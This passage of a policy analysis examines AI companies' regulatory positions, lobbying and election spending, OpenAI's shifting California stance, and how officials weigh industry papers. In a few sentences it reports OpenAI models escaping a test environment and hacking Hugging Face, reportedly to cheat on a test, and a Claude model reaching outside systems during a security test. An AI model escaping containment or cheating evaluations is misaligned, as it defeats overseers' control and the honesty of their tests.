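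Of the three arguments, AI nationalism has the best evidence of being common, because other researchers found it using other methods. Experts told Wei and colleagues that companies regularly warned policymakers against regulation because America had to win an arms race with China. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) calls the underlying belief the "Regulation Sacrifice" and says many policymakers around the world have adopted it since 2022. Abiri accepts that AI creates national security problems but argues that these are a reason for stronger regulation.

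### Counting capture in the news

*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) contains the largest count of industry tactics. The team listed 27 "mechanisms" of capture, ranging from lobbying and bribery to exaggerating what a technology can do. They based the list on earlier research into industries such as tobacco and oil, and on ten months of weekly discussions about AI news. Two team members then read each of 100 news articles, labelled the mechanisms they saw, and settled their differences by discussion. They found 249 cases in 89 of the articles.

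In a summary on the website of the lab that led the study, Birhane and colleagues say that all 100 articles appeared around four events: AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France, and the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act. According to the paper, only 75 were selected that way, all from Reuters. The other 25 came from a collection that researchers had deliberately built from articles about regulation and capture and shared in a private forum. The two sets gave very different results.

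| | 25 articles from the researchers' collection | 75 Reuters articles |
|---|---|---|
| Cases found | 79 | 170 |
| Cases per article | 3.2 | 2.3 |
| Articles with lobbying | 40% | 3% |
| Articles with a "revolving door" between government and industry | 24% | 5% |
| Articles with complaints about "red tape" | 28% | 11% |

Lobbying was about 13 times as common in one set as in the other, although both covered the same industry in roughly the same years. The difference lies in who chose the articles and what journalists had written about. The same is true of any count based on news:

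cases counted = cases that happened × chance that a chosen article reports each one

Suppose companies held 1,000 private meetings with officials and were accused of breaking the law 20 times. If the articles the researchers chose reported one in 500 of the meetings and 90% of the accusations, the researchers would count two meetings and 18 accusations. Accusations would appear nine times as common as meetings, when meetings were really 50 times as common.

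The second-largest group of cases, after attempts to influence public debate, involved companies that broke existing laws or interpreted them in disputed ways. This may be partly because lawsuits and fines are more likely to make the news than private conversations with officials. Birhane and colleagues also kept only Reuters articles with certain words in the headline, including "antitrust" and the names of several large companies, which probably brought in more legal disputes.

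Many of the 249 cases wouldn't count as capture under Wei and colleagues' definition, because they needn't involve any change in policy. A company that infringes copyright, for example, may do real harm without influencing a regulator. Other labels depend on political judgement, since a coder must decide what benefits the public before deciding that someone has "irrationally" presented a private interest as a public benefit. The two coders had chosen exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 articles before discussing their labels, and had none in common for 35, so another pair might have reached a different consensus.

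Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that their study doesn't measure how much capture occurs or whether the tactics affected regulation. Yet they write that it shows the "breadth and depth of regulatory capture", and urge policymakers to treat the problem as an emergency. Investigators can use the 27 mechanisms as a checklist, but the count can't support that conclusion.

News reports are better evidence of public arguments, because journalists can quote them. About half of the articles contained an argument that the researchers thought served to justify capture. The most common argument, that regulation stifles innovation, appeared in 16 articles, and complaints about red tape appeared in 15. Birhane and colleagues also found officials repeating industry's arguments, most often about competitiveness. But as with the Senate hearings, a news report of a minister's speech rarely shows where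 the minister got the idea.

### Who accuses whom of capture

Critics of AI companies accuse them of regulatory capture. Investors and companies that oppose regulation make the same accusation, usually against larger rivals that have asked for rules. Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of some of these accusations and cite the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz among their examples. Transformer's *The “ethics vs safety” fight misses the real enemy* points out that the firm's co-founder Marc Andreessen campaigns against AI safety efforts while the firm holds a very large portfolio of AI investments. The companies in that portfolio may escape regulation if legislators come to see every proposed licence as an attempt at capture by OpenAI.

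People who lose a policy fight also have a reason to blame regulatory capture. *Regulatory Capture's Self‐Serving Application* (Yackee, 2022) uses data on 41 US Food and Drug Administration regulations and guidance documents to argue that organisations are more likely to call a process captured when they don't get what they want. Campaign groups can do this as easily as companies. Such claims can also affect policy. Wei and colleagues cite research on Boston, where claims of capture helped to legitimise the deregulation of the ride-for-hire industry.

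Some writers cite the risk of capture when arguing about how to design AI regulation. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) opposes a central government regulator partly because AI companies could influence it. It adds that teachers, lawyers, doctors and other groups threatened by AI might use the regulator to protect themselves, a danger that most critics of the industry overlook. That is a fair point against a powerful agency, but private bodies can be influenced too. Experts told Wei and colleagues that auditors might go easy on the AI companies they assess, because of poor incentives or simply because they attend the same events. *Law Proofing the Future* warns that regulators are especially vulnerable to capture in fast-moving industries, but it doesn't conclude that all regulation is futile.

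An accuser's motives don't show whether the accusation is true. A venture capitalist with money in start-ups may be right that a licence would shut them out. According to New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, Carpenter and Moss found that most people who allege capture make no rigorous attempt to establish cause and effect. The legal scholar Reiss (2012) objects to "name calling" for a similar reason. Companies can help regulators avoid unintended consequences, so whether a close relationship with industry serves the public is an empirical question, and the answer may differ between agencies.

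The 2023 dispute over licensing is a good test of these standards. Opponents could name the rule they feared and the start-ups it might hurt, which many accusers can't do. But Congress didn't pass a licensing law, and OpenAI later stopped asking for one, so the attempt at influence didn't result in captured policy. If Congress passed the MONITOR Act's licensing scheme, critics would probably revive the accusation, but they would have to explain why OpenAI, the supposed beneficiary, had by then proposed a plan without licences.

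## Company statements compared with lobbying, spending and later conduct

Checking a company's comments on its own regulation against public records and news reports is fairer than simply accusing it of self-interest. Companies have to disclose what they spend on federal lobbying, legislative committees record who opposed a bill, and journalists report what a company did after it announced a position.

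### Testing for commercial interest

Five questions cover most of what these records can show:

1. Does the proposal cost its author anything beyond what the company already does?
2. Would it cost rivals more? The answer usually depends on thresholds and exemptions.
3. Does the company lobby for it, for example in letters to legislators?
4. Does the company still support the idea once it becomes a bill with deadlines and fines?
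5. Does the company follow the rule before it is law?

For the first two questions, only the extra cost matters:

added cost = cost of obeying the rule − cost of what the company would do anyway

If a law required safety monitoring that costs $50 million a year, a company that already planned to spend $45 million on it would pay $5 million more, while a rival with no monitoring would pay the full $50 million. The first company could believe in the law and still gain from it, but it could no longer cut its monitoring in a bad year.

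Knowing whether a company would profit from a policy it supports helps to show whether the company means what it says, because support that goes against a company's interests is harder to fake. This doesn't show whether the policy is good, since a company can profit from a rule that saves lives.

### Federal lobbying

*Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026), by the campaign group Issue One, gives spending for all five companies between April and June 2026, taken from their quarterly filings. Together they spent about $17.5 million. The earlier figures come from Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025) and *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026).

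| Company | April–June 2026 | Earlier quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | Nearly $6 million | $5.8 million (July–September 2025) |
| Google (Alphabet) | $5.3 million | $3.6 million (July–September 2025) |
| Microsoft | About $3 million | $2 million (July–September 2025) |
| Anthropic | $1.97 million | $1.6 million (January–March 2026) |
| OpenAI | $1.2 million | $1 million (January–March 2026) |

*Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta spent $5.9 million on lobbying between July and September 2026, again the most of any large technology company. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia spent a combined $7.5 million in the same months, 61% more than a year earlier. POGO calls this a 23% increase on the previous quarter, which implies about $6.1 million for April to June,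 but Issue One's figures in the table add up to $4.4 million for the same three companies. The two groups must be counting differently.

Issue One also reports $41.8 million over six months for a larger set of technology companies and trade associations, 10% more than a year before. One of its headings wrongly gives this as the total for April to June. Issue One's earlier *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026) put the first three months at $20 million.

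It is hard to tell from these figures what the companies wanted, because the filings list the bills and subjects a company lobbied on but not which side it took. Meta and Google also lobby on privacy, taxes and trade, so their lead over OpenAI partly reflects how many businesses they run. Federal filings also leave out lobbying in state capitals, where most AI law has been made so far.

Private lobbying can also differ from a company's public positions. Issue One, which campaigns against the industry's influence, says that Meta worked privately to add language to the Kids Online Safety Act, a Senate bill, that would have given the industry total immunity from claims about child safety and privacy. This account of private talks needs independent confirmation. If it is right, Meta's most important request to Congress would be missing from its website, as OpenAI's 2022 white paper on European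 law was missing from OpenAI's.

### Election spending

AI companies and their executives have spent far more on elections than on federal lobbying. Much of the money has gone to super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counts over $180 million given before the 2026 midterm elections to super PACs and to groups that don't disclose their donors. The donors it names are OpenAI, Anthropic, Sam Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz.

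The best-funded side opposes state regulation. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes super PACs backed by OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz that aimed to block state AI rules and punish the legislators behind them. *주별 AI 규제 반대하던 오픈AI "캘리포니아 AI 규제법 강화"⋯입장 바꾼 이유는?* (Kim, 2026), a Korean news report, attributes a large donation to OpenAI's president, Brockman, personally. The money went to Leading the Future, a super PAC that wants federal rules in place of many state ones. OpenAI can fairly say that Brockman's donation isn't company policy, but he helps run the company, and a legislator deciding whether to sponsor an AI bill would probably worry more about the super PAC than about whether the money was his or OpenAI's.

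Anthropic has funded the other side, announcing a $20 million donation in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. That is about a ninth of the $180 million, so unless Anthropic gave much more later in the year, its opponents had far more to spend. Still, Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI Action exaggerated when he told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". Campaign Legal Center also obscures the disagreement by treating the donations as one industry's effort to get its preferred policies.

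### OpenAI's changed position in California

OpenAI lobbied against SB 53, California's transparency law, in 2025. In an open letter that August, it asked the state to accept federal or European commitments instead and to protect start-ups from compliance costs, which it said large firms could absorb but early-stage teams often could not.

On 21 August 2026, OpenAI asked California to make the same law stricter (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). It wanted developers to monitor models during training and testing for serious incidents, such as breaking into computer systems, and to improve security throughout development. A month earlier, two of OpenAI's models had escaped a secure test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, reportedly to find information that would help them cheat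 on a test.

On 9 September, OpenAI endorsed four more California bills:

| Bill | Who has to do something | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| SB 813 | A new state commission | Publish standards for assessing AI, and criteria for recognising the most capable auditors |
| AB 1405 | AI auditors | Register with the state and meet rules on independence and transparency |
| SB 1119 | Companies whose companion chatbots children use | Check ages, assess risks, offer parental controls and undergo outside audits |
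| AB 1864 | Companies that make synthetic DNA, or desktop equipment for making it | Follow federal screening standards |

Of the four, only SB 1119 places substantial duties directly on OpenAI. SB 813 could matter a great deal if California later makes audits compulsory. But in the version analysed by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2026), a company would not be liable solely for failing to meet one of the commission's standards.

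Lehane attributed OpenAI's change of mind on some of these bills to new capabilities, but didn't say which bills or whether OpenAI had opposed any of them. The Assembly committee recorded opposition to SB 813 from technology trade associations in July 2026, and the California Senate Judiciary Committee recorded similar opposition to AB 1405 in 2025. A company doesn't always agree with its trade associations, so this doesn't prove that OpenAI itself opposed either bill. The documented reversal is on SB 53, which Lehane's post lists among the laws OpenAI "has supported" without mentioning the lobbying against it.

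OpenAI also endorsed the four bills late, after the legislature had passed them, so it could only encourage the governor to sign them. According to LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026), SB 813 became law on the day OpenAI endorsed it, and Stanciuc reports that Governor Newsom had signed two of the four the day before.

SB 1119 is better evidence of a change in OpenAI's approach. The California law is named after a teenager who took his own life after consulting ChatGPT. OpenAI (2026) told Governor Newsom on 28 August that it "strongly supports" the bill. *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift* (Forlini, 2026) treats the company's negotiations over the bill as a sign of a new approach to the states. Negotiating gives a company some influence over what it later endorses, but also means taking a position while the text can still change.

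### Proposals held until after the midterms

On 1 November, two days before the midterm elections, VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Behind the Curtain*, reported that OpenAI had been stockpiling policy proposals since August for release after the vote. Some were new and some "repackaged". They covered four subjects:

- mandatory safeguards for the most powerful systems, which Lehane called "speed limits"
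- commitments to communities near data centres, and state legislation giving residents a say in how companies build them
- help for workers and new businesses
- American leadership on global standards

OpenAI also planned to start calling its data centres "AI compute campuses".

VandeHei and Allen expected Democrats to win the House and AI companies to face harsher treatment in Washington. OpenAI wanted to align itself with the new Congress and reach possible candidates for the 2028 presidential election. It published its first proposals, on data centres, on Thursday 5 November, after a Democratic landslide, according to ABC News' *OpenAI issues new data center policies after midterm elections* (2026).

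Lehane told VandeHei and Allen that the company's priorities and urgency were a response to "rapidly advancing capabilities". That could explain the content of the proposals but not their release date, since the danger from the models did not suddenly increase on election day. Lehane had also warned in September that the greater risk was "waiting too long" to take a first step, but by then his team had been holding back proposals for a month.

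The delay has a reasonable defence, since few legislators read policy papers in the last weeks of a campaign, and the outgoing Congress was due back on 9 November with time to pass a bill. OpenAI had also published its main safety requests in June and September. The delay is good evidence that OpenAI times its publications for political effect, as most organisations that lobby do, but weak evidence that it doesn't believe what it publishes.

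### Two explanations for the change

The charitable explanation is that OpenAI changed its mind because of what its models had done and might soon be able to do. Its own systems had broken into another company, and it then found that its next model, Astra, might be able to carry out sophisticated cyberattacks on its own. OpenAI said the new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". These experiences could easily have led the company to conclude that voluntary rules aren't enough.

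Under the strategic interpretation, OpenAI is asking for rules it can already meet. In his September post, Lehane says OpenAI has expanded its monitoring of models in training and testing, and asks for a law requiring monitoring. Darren Kimura, the chief executive of AI Squared, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that such requirements could create a "moat" by raising costs for smaller developers. He thought the protections might also be necessary.

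The moat argument is weaker than it sounds. SB 53's main duties apply only to large companies, and Lehane wants federal safety rules to apply only to a handful of well-resourced laboratories. A start-up would have no compliance costs until it became large. Such rules would mostly burden rivals such as Meta or xAI if they had less monitoring in place, and they could afford to catch up. Kimura also has a commercial interest in the subject, because his company sells systems for controlling AI.

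A better strategic explanation is that OpenAI expects regulation anyway and wants to influence it. Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI's political strategy* describes the company's state campaign as a backup plan that it adopted because the industry's push for a friendly federal law was failing. It aimed to get states to pass safety laws "that the industry can live with". Lehane calls this "reverse federalism", because Congress would later copy what the states had agreed on. *OpenAI expands policy team amid legislative headwinds* (Curi, 2026) reports that OpenAI was also expanding its state policy team in early September.

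If either reading is correct, OpenAI would be likely to endorse rules it already follows, and to do so soon after an embarrassing incident. The endorsements therefore don't show which reading is correct, but other evidence could.

The most useful evidence of OpenAI's motives would be its support for a rule that it doesn't yet meet and would find expensive. A company worried about its own models should be willing to accept some such rules, while one protecting its position would avoid them. The obvious candidate is a federal power to block releases, which all three bills in Congress would create. So far OpenAI has backed only parts of the FRONTIER Act, including its audits.

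OpenAI's position on liability is less encouraging. In April 2026 it supported an Illinois bill that would limit developers' liability for catastrophic harm, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm*. Two months later, in its federal plan, it opposed "blanket" safe harbours. These positions are compatible if the Illinois protection was narrow enough, but someone who read only the federal plan would not guess that OpenAI had just supported the Illinois bill.

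OpenAI's support for strict bills would count for more if it came before their first committee votes, when opponents can still defeat them, rather than after the legislature has passed them. Continued support would also count for more if Washington became friendlier to the industry. If Leading the Future keeps attacking legislators for sponsoring the kind of state law OpenAI now praises, OpenAI could say publicly that it disagrees with its president's super PAC.

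OpenAI's decisions in late September are the best evidence for the benign reading. It paused training of its most capable models on the 25th, and three days later said it would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of safety concerns (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). No law required either decision, and both delayed products that OpenAI could have sold. But the same source, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, also reports a New York Times investigation, published on the 29th, which found that OpenAI executives had dismissed employees' warnings about weak oversight of model testing to keep releases on schedule. OpenAI may have changed course after ignoring those warnings, or it may have paused partly because government websites were among its models' targets and the risk to the company had become too great.

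### Anthropic

Anthropic's June 2026 framework would expose the company to fines based on worldwide revenue, rising with repeated violations, and would let the government block its models. The reporting duties would cost it much less. Anthropic already publishes risk reports and lets METR review them, so a rival that did neither would have more work to do to comply. Critics attribute the same advantage to OpenAI, and the same reply applies here, because Anthropic's framework exempts small companies.

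Anthropic has also changed its position. The California Assembly committee's analysis quotes a March 2024 post in which the company said it expected outside testing to become a legal requirement eventually, but that "it's not obvious what would be appropriate or effective today". That year it sought weaker enforcement in SB 1047. It later endorsed SB 53, but only after the audits were removed, and in 2026 it asked for binding rules. Anthropic's change is easier to believe in one respect, because the company had predicted its later position in writing. But a company can put off the burden of strict rules for a long time by favouring milder ones now and strict ones later.

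Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has also called for stricter rules than those the company drafted. In the June essay that the committee quoted, he compares AI models to airplanes and says that government should block or reverse their release if they don't meet high safety standards. The framework Anthropic published alongside the essay doesn't require approval before release, and the company says policymakers could begin with a "lighter-touch approach".

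Anthropic's $20 million contribution to Public First Action is the best evidence that it lobbies for the policies its publications recommend, since few companies pay to elect people who want to regulate them. The contribution may also serve a commercial purpose, because Anthropic presents itself as the more careful developer and benefits when customers and officials care about safety.

Anthropic's conduct in September was mixed. On 12 September, Amodei published another essay, which called on the industry to improve AI's capabilities more slowly and promised outside evaluators embedded access to Anthropic's systems. A few days earlier, the researcher Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic. Coxon, who had also worked at OpenAI, wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". The next day, Anthropic disclosed a fourth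 incident in which a Claude model had reached outside computer systems during a security test. Anthropic had been the first to call for a slowdown, but OpenAI then went further by pausing training.

The next good test is the revised FRONTIER Act, the federal bill closest to Anthropic's framework. If Anthropic publicly supported the bill with its blocking power intact, it would commit itself to more than it does in the framework.

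### Google

The audits proposed in Google's June 2026 paper would add little to Google's own costs, because the company already has a safety framework and the first audits would only check whether it followed that framework. The plan could burden rivals more than Anthropic's plan would, because Google's computing threshold applies to companies of any size. A small laboratory that trained one very large model would face the same audits as Google, with much less money to pay for them.

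It is hard to tell whether Google lobbies for this plan. Google paid for 111 lobbyists between April and June, the most of the six companies Issue One counted. But the paper came out on 25 June, so nearly all of the $5.3 million Google spent that quarter went to other issues or to preparing for the proposal. None of the three main federal bills includes the industry-funded regulator Google proposes, so no bill has yet tested whether Google would support its own plan.

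Google could follow much of its own proposal by hiring an auditor, without waiting for Congress. Demis Hassabis endorsed Amodei's September essay but, according to Lau and colleagues, did not announce a similar commitment. But Google signed an accord with President Trump on 29 September, as did OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. The signatories promised to use independent external auditors and have an independent committee review the findings. On outside checks, the accord goes at least as far as Google's paper, but it is voluntary, and it came when the White House was offering self-policing as the alternative to new regulation. Google would show more commitment by naming its auditor and publishing the findings.

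### The antitrust suit

Publishing a position can also create legal risk. On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, four paying subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini filed a proposed class action against OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google. They allege that the companies broke antitrust law by coordinating a slowdown.

American antitrust law forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict what they sell, but a company may decide on its own to slow down. Similar behaviour by several companies isn't enough to prove an agreement. The subscribers can point out that Altman answered Amodei's essay the day it appeared, saying he agreed and would match Anthropic's commitment, which looks a little like an offer and an acceptance. The companies can reply that the essay's specific commitment was to give outside evaluators access, which doesn't restrict anyone's products. The case against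 Google and SpaceXAI looks weaker because Hassabis and Musk praised the essay without promising anything similar.

AI companies face much less antitrust risk if they ask the government for a rule that slows them all down than if they agree to slow down among themselves. In 1961 the Supreme Court held that railroads had not violated antitrust law by campaigning together for laws that would hurt truckers. By the same reasoning, AI companies can jointly ask Congress for a slowdown. The difference in risk gives them a commercial reason to prefer a binding law, whatever they think about safety.

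The suit also makes it harder to tell whether a company follows its proposals before they become law. In his 9 September post, Lehane had offered to develop voluntary standards with other laboratories, "with or without government support", and said the industry needed shared standards for when development should slow or stop. If OpenAI says less about this from now on, it may be acting on legal advice. Gold reports that AI laboratories were raising antitrust in Washington that quarter. Any protection from antitrust law would make it easier for them to cooperate on safety, but if badly drafted, it could also make it easier for them to cooperate on prices.

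## How officials and researchers weigh company documents against independent work

Officials rarely have time to study a company's lobbying record, so they have to judge its papers mostly by their contents and who sent them. Most research on how officials do this covers environmental regulation and other long-established areas. There is less evidence about AI, and most of it concerns legislators.

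### What regulators do with comments

Tran and colleagues report that in a 2024 survey by Topazian, McGinty and Hearne, 115 former regulators at the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) said they valued comments with data and technical recommendations. The survey was not about AI, and it records what regulators remembered valuing, which may differ from what influenced their decisions. If officials working on AI have the same preference, frontier developers should benefit, because they have data that nobody else can supply.

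However, regulators don't accept all the data they receive. Meyer, Boxer and colleagues (2026) write in *How can academic researchers more effectively contribute to environmental toxicology and health* that the systematic reviews policymakers use often keep only about 5% of the papers they find, because the rest fail to meet criteria that many academics don't know about. Company data can meet such criteria. Pesticide makers have to supply toxicity data to register a product, so the EPA routinely relies on evidence from companies with a stake in the outcome, but it sets requirements for the studies. AI policy has no such agreed criteria, so each official has to decide how to judge the evidence.

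Alexander Love studied what agencies did with comments in 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023. About two-thirds of the agencies' citations to comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often cited comments they went on to reject, particularly those from well-resourced groups, which Love attributes to their wanting a record that would stand up in court. This study wasn't about AI either, but it suggests that OpenAI's name could appear throughout an agency's explanation of a rule without OpenAI having got its way. Even a citation that came with a change doesn't prove influence, since the agency may have already planned to make the change the comment asked for.

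Whether a public comment changes a rule also depends on what it asks for. In *When Will They Listen?*, Shapiro looked at rules that had attracted a lot of public attention. Comments that only asked for clearer language led to changes more than half the time, and comments on substance did so much less often. Agencies answered legal objections at length but rarely changed policy because of them.

*DOCKET* (2026), a benchmark for AI tools that give feedback on proposed rules, includes a test of whether agencies borrow commenters' words. A language model compared 1,000 comments with the matching provisions of the proposed and final rules. By its classification, the agency adopted the commenter's phrasing in 13.8% of cases, met the concern in its own words in 15.8%, and rejected the suggestion in 35.4%, with no sign of influence in the rest. An annotator agreed with only 80% of the cases of borrowed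 phrasing, so the true rate of borrowing may be closer to 11%. Borrowing was more common in provisions that the agency added after the comment period (26%) than in those it modified (10.8%), so new clauses are the best place to start when comparing a company's paper with a final rule.

Most of these studies don't compare their results with what agencies do when nobody comments. Fan and Yao (2026), in *Who Gets Heeded?*, make that comparison for the EPA. They split the proposed rules into 12,243 obligations, such as a deadline or a reporting duty, and matched them with comments. The agency revised 69% of the obligations that five or more commenters had addressed. But it also revised 51.5% of the others, and most of its revisions were to obligations that no commenter had mentioned.

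Part of that gap arises because some rules attract both more comments and more revision. Within a single rule, the odds of revision were 1.54 times as high for the heavily discussed obligations, but the 95% confidence interval of 0.83 to 2.87 is compatible with no effect. Whether commenters supported or opposed an obligation also made little difference. The researchers conclude that the inequality arises earlier, because some groups have more resources to find the obligations worth contesting. Unlike most people affected by a 200-page proposal, a frontier developer with a policy team can do this.

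Tran and colleagues describe early studies that found little sign that businesses get more from rulemaking than others do, and later studies, with more data, that found businesses had disproportionate influence. Researchers can't yet answer the question for AI because most federal requests for comment on AI have been requests for information (RFIs), which don't require agencies to respond to comments, and many haven't led to a rule that researchers could compare with the comments.

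### Legislators and their staff

Legislators are freer than agencies to ignore the documents they receive, but they often have less knowledge to judge them with. Transformer's *How to fill Congress’s AI knowledge gap* reports that legislators in 48 states introduced 1,346 AI bills in one year. It quotes Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, on the "dearth of technical talent" available to politicians, especially on the right.

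In an experiment published in 2023, the political scientists Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,000 US state legislators. Some legislators received expert information about AI, some received a story about its effects on people, and a control group received neither. The researchers then tracked whether legislators' offices engaged with the material, for example by following links. Stories drew about as much engagement as expert information.

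*In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (2024), an LSE article about the experiment, adds that engagement was much higher in legislatures with more staff and resources, and among legislators from states that had not yet passed a law on AI. A company paper that opens with a good story, as OpenAI's Blueprint does with the car, may therefore do well among legislators who are still deciding what they think. But a legislator who follows a link won't necessarily vote for a bill. Every message also came from a think tank, so the experiment can't show whether a company's name would have put legislators off.

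Evidence on whom legislators trust is weaker. For *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff surveyed state legislators in late 2021 and early 2022 and studied AI laws in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois. Only 129 of the 7,355 legislators they invited took part, and those 129 may have been unusually interested in AI. The researchers argue that early AI bills won votes from both parties partly because legislators deferred to nonpartisan experts, especially academics. They expected technology executives and civil rights groups to be riskier messengers, because one party or the other may already distrust them. If they are right, companies benefit when academics make their case, and officials have reason to ask who funded those academics.

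In Congress, staff do much of the reading. The Brennan Center reports that staff across the political spectrum trust Congress's own nonpartisan agencies, such as the Government Accountability Office. Those agencies could check a company's claims, but Congress abolished the one that specialised in technology, the Office of Technology Assessment, in 1995. A Belfer Center report based on interviews and a survey found that committee staff often evaluate technical information and put colleagues in touch with experts. Committee staff will probably examine a company's white paper more closely than staff in an individual member's office would.

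The Brennan Center also cites research which found that behavioural health bills were more than three times as likely to become law if they mentioned scientific evidence. The citations may not be the reason, because a sponsor with enough staff to find the evidence is also better placed to pass the bill. If citations do help, they help regardless of the evidence's quality.

Independent work faces its own difficulty in Congress because the two parties read different research. Tran and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Furnas, LaPira and Wang, which looked at the science that congressional committees and think tanks used and found that only 5% of the papers were cited by both sides. A careful university study of AI licensing could easily reach only the half of Congress that already favoured licences.

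#### Sources officials may not see

Officials can also absorb company views through AI tools, without reading a company document. The consultancy Penta Group surveyed 2,060 federal policymakers and senior staff, and 27% said that AI informed their perspective on a topic, up from 17% a year earlier. Axios' *AI use surges among policymakers* (2026) reports that this put AI level with experts and web searches. The most common use was background research. A staff member who asks ChatGPT to explain the case for federal preemption is using the product of a company that lobbies for it, and may not check the answer's sources. The survey contains no evidence that the answers favour the companies, but this would be worth testing because even a small slant would reach many offices.

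*U.S. State Guidance on AI in K-12 Education* (2026) examines the sources that state education departments cite in their advice on classroom AI, and finds that they may be drawing on a narrow group of closely linked organisations. These include Code.org, which helped to launch a project called TeachAI and co-wrote its toolkit. The study calls this "soft" outsourcing, in which a state lets outsiders produce the knowledge without paying them. States may do this because they lack time and expertise. Code.org's donors have included Microsoft, Google and Amazon, though its work looks independent because it is a nonprofit. An official would have to look up the funding before treating its advice on AI as independent.

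### What official inquiries have said

In its June 2025 report, which became the basis of SB 53, the expert group that Governor Newsom appointed in California considered how far to rely on industry. It cited tobacco and oil companies, which had publicly denied or played down dangers that their own research had identified. The group wanted governments to have ways of checking what AI developers told them, including outside evaluation and protection for whistleblowers. The group was not wholly independent of the industry, since one of its leaders, Fei-Fei Li, had recently co-founded an AI company, World Labs.

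The oil case gives a reason not to dismiss corporate research. Exxon's scientists forecast global warming quite accurately from the late 1970s, and outsiders would have been right to believe the company's science and distrust its advertisements. Some of that science appeared in academic journals from the 1980s, but the advertisements reached a much wider public.

In a February 2024 report on large language models, Britain's House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee called the risk of regulatory capture "real and growing", but also said that government should encourage links with industry because it needed the expertise. Most of the safeguards it suggested were procedural, such as giving officials more technical training, inviting outsiders to challenge draft policies, and publishing proposed technical standards for consultation. These would help against a misleading white paper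 whether or not its author meant to mislead.

Questioning officials can bring out facts that a company doesn't have to put in a policy paper and that the paper's readers have no way to ask for. At an Australian Senate inquiry hearing in September 2024, a Meta executive at first denied that the company had used Australians' Facebook and Instagram posts going back to 2007 to train its AI. She then agreed with a second senator, David Shoebridge, that Meta had taken every public post since that year unless the user had made it private.

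### How researchers mark company work

Researchers who review the evidence on AI can't leave out company work, because so much of the technical literature comes from the companies. The January 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report, an assessment by about 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, marked company-linked references with an asterisk. A reference got one if an AI company had published it, or if it was a preprint and at least half of its authors worked at for-profit AI companies.

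Under this rule, OpenAI's Economic Blueprint and Anthropic's frameworks would get asterisks. The rule is easy to apply because it requires no judgement about quality, but it misses many company ties. A preprint with four company authors out of ten gets no asterisk, and neither does an article written entirely by company staff once a journal has accepted it. The second exemption implies that peer review is enough to offset an author's employer. The rule also ignores funding, so a professor's study paid for by a developer is treated the same as one paid for by a public research council.

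The exemption for published articles matters less in AI than in other fields because AI research relies heavily on preprints. Tran and colleagues cite a study by Suh and Byrne, which found that preprints rose from 5% of citations in AI policy documents in 2015 to 40% in 2024. They also draw a comparison with tobacco, where Hemmerich, Klein and Berman found that opponents of US rules relied more than supporters did on sources that had not been peer reviewed or had conflicts of interest. Nobody has published an equivalent count for supporters and opponents of AI rules.

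### Evidence from medicine

Readers can learn from an asterisk who wrote a document, but not how much less to trust it. The best evidence on how much less to trust company-funded work comes from medicine, because companies and public bodies often pay for studies of the same treatments.

In a 2017 review for Cochrane, an organisation that compiles medical research, Lundh and colleagues combined 75 papers comparing industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to report that a treatment worked (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach conclusions that favoured the sponsor (1.19 to 1.51). Their conclusions also matched their results less often than those of other studies did.

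The sponsored studies did about as well as the others on the usual checks, such as whether researchers had assigned patients to treatments properly, and they did better at concealing from patients and doctors who had received which treatment. Poor technique therefore did not explain the difference. The bias probably enters in other ways, since a company can test its drug against a weak competitor, choose the outcome most likely to look good, or leave a disappointing study unpublished.

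A sponsored study is still quite useful as evidence when the ratio is 1.27. The table is for a reader who starts out thinking the drug has a 50% chance of working, and its probabilities are invented to give a ratio close to Cochrane's.

| | Independent study | Company-funded study |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a favourable result if the drug works | 80% | 90% |
| Chance of a favourable result if it doesn't | 20% | 40% |
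| Reader's belief after a favourable result | 80% | 69% |
| Reader's belief after an unfavourable result | 20% | 14% |

Each figure in the third row is the first row divided by the sum of the first two, for example 90 ÷ (90 + 40) = 69%. A favourable result from the company should still change the reader's view substantially, though less than the same result from an independent team. An unfavourable result should change it more if it comes from the company, which had every reason to avoid it.

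#### How physicians discount sponsored trials

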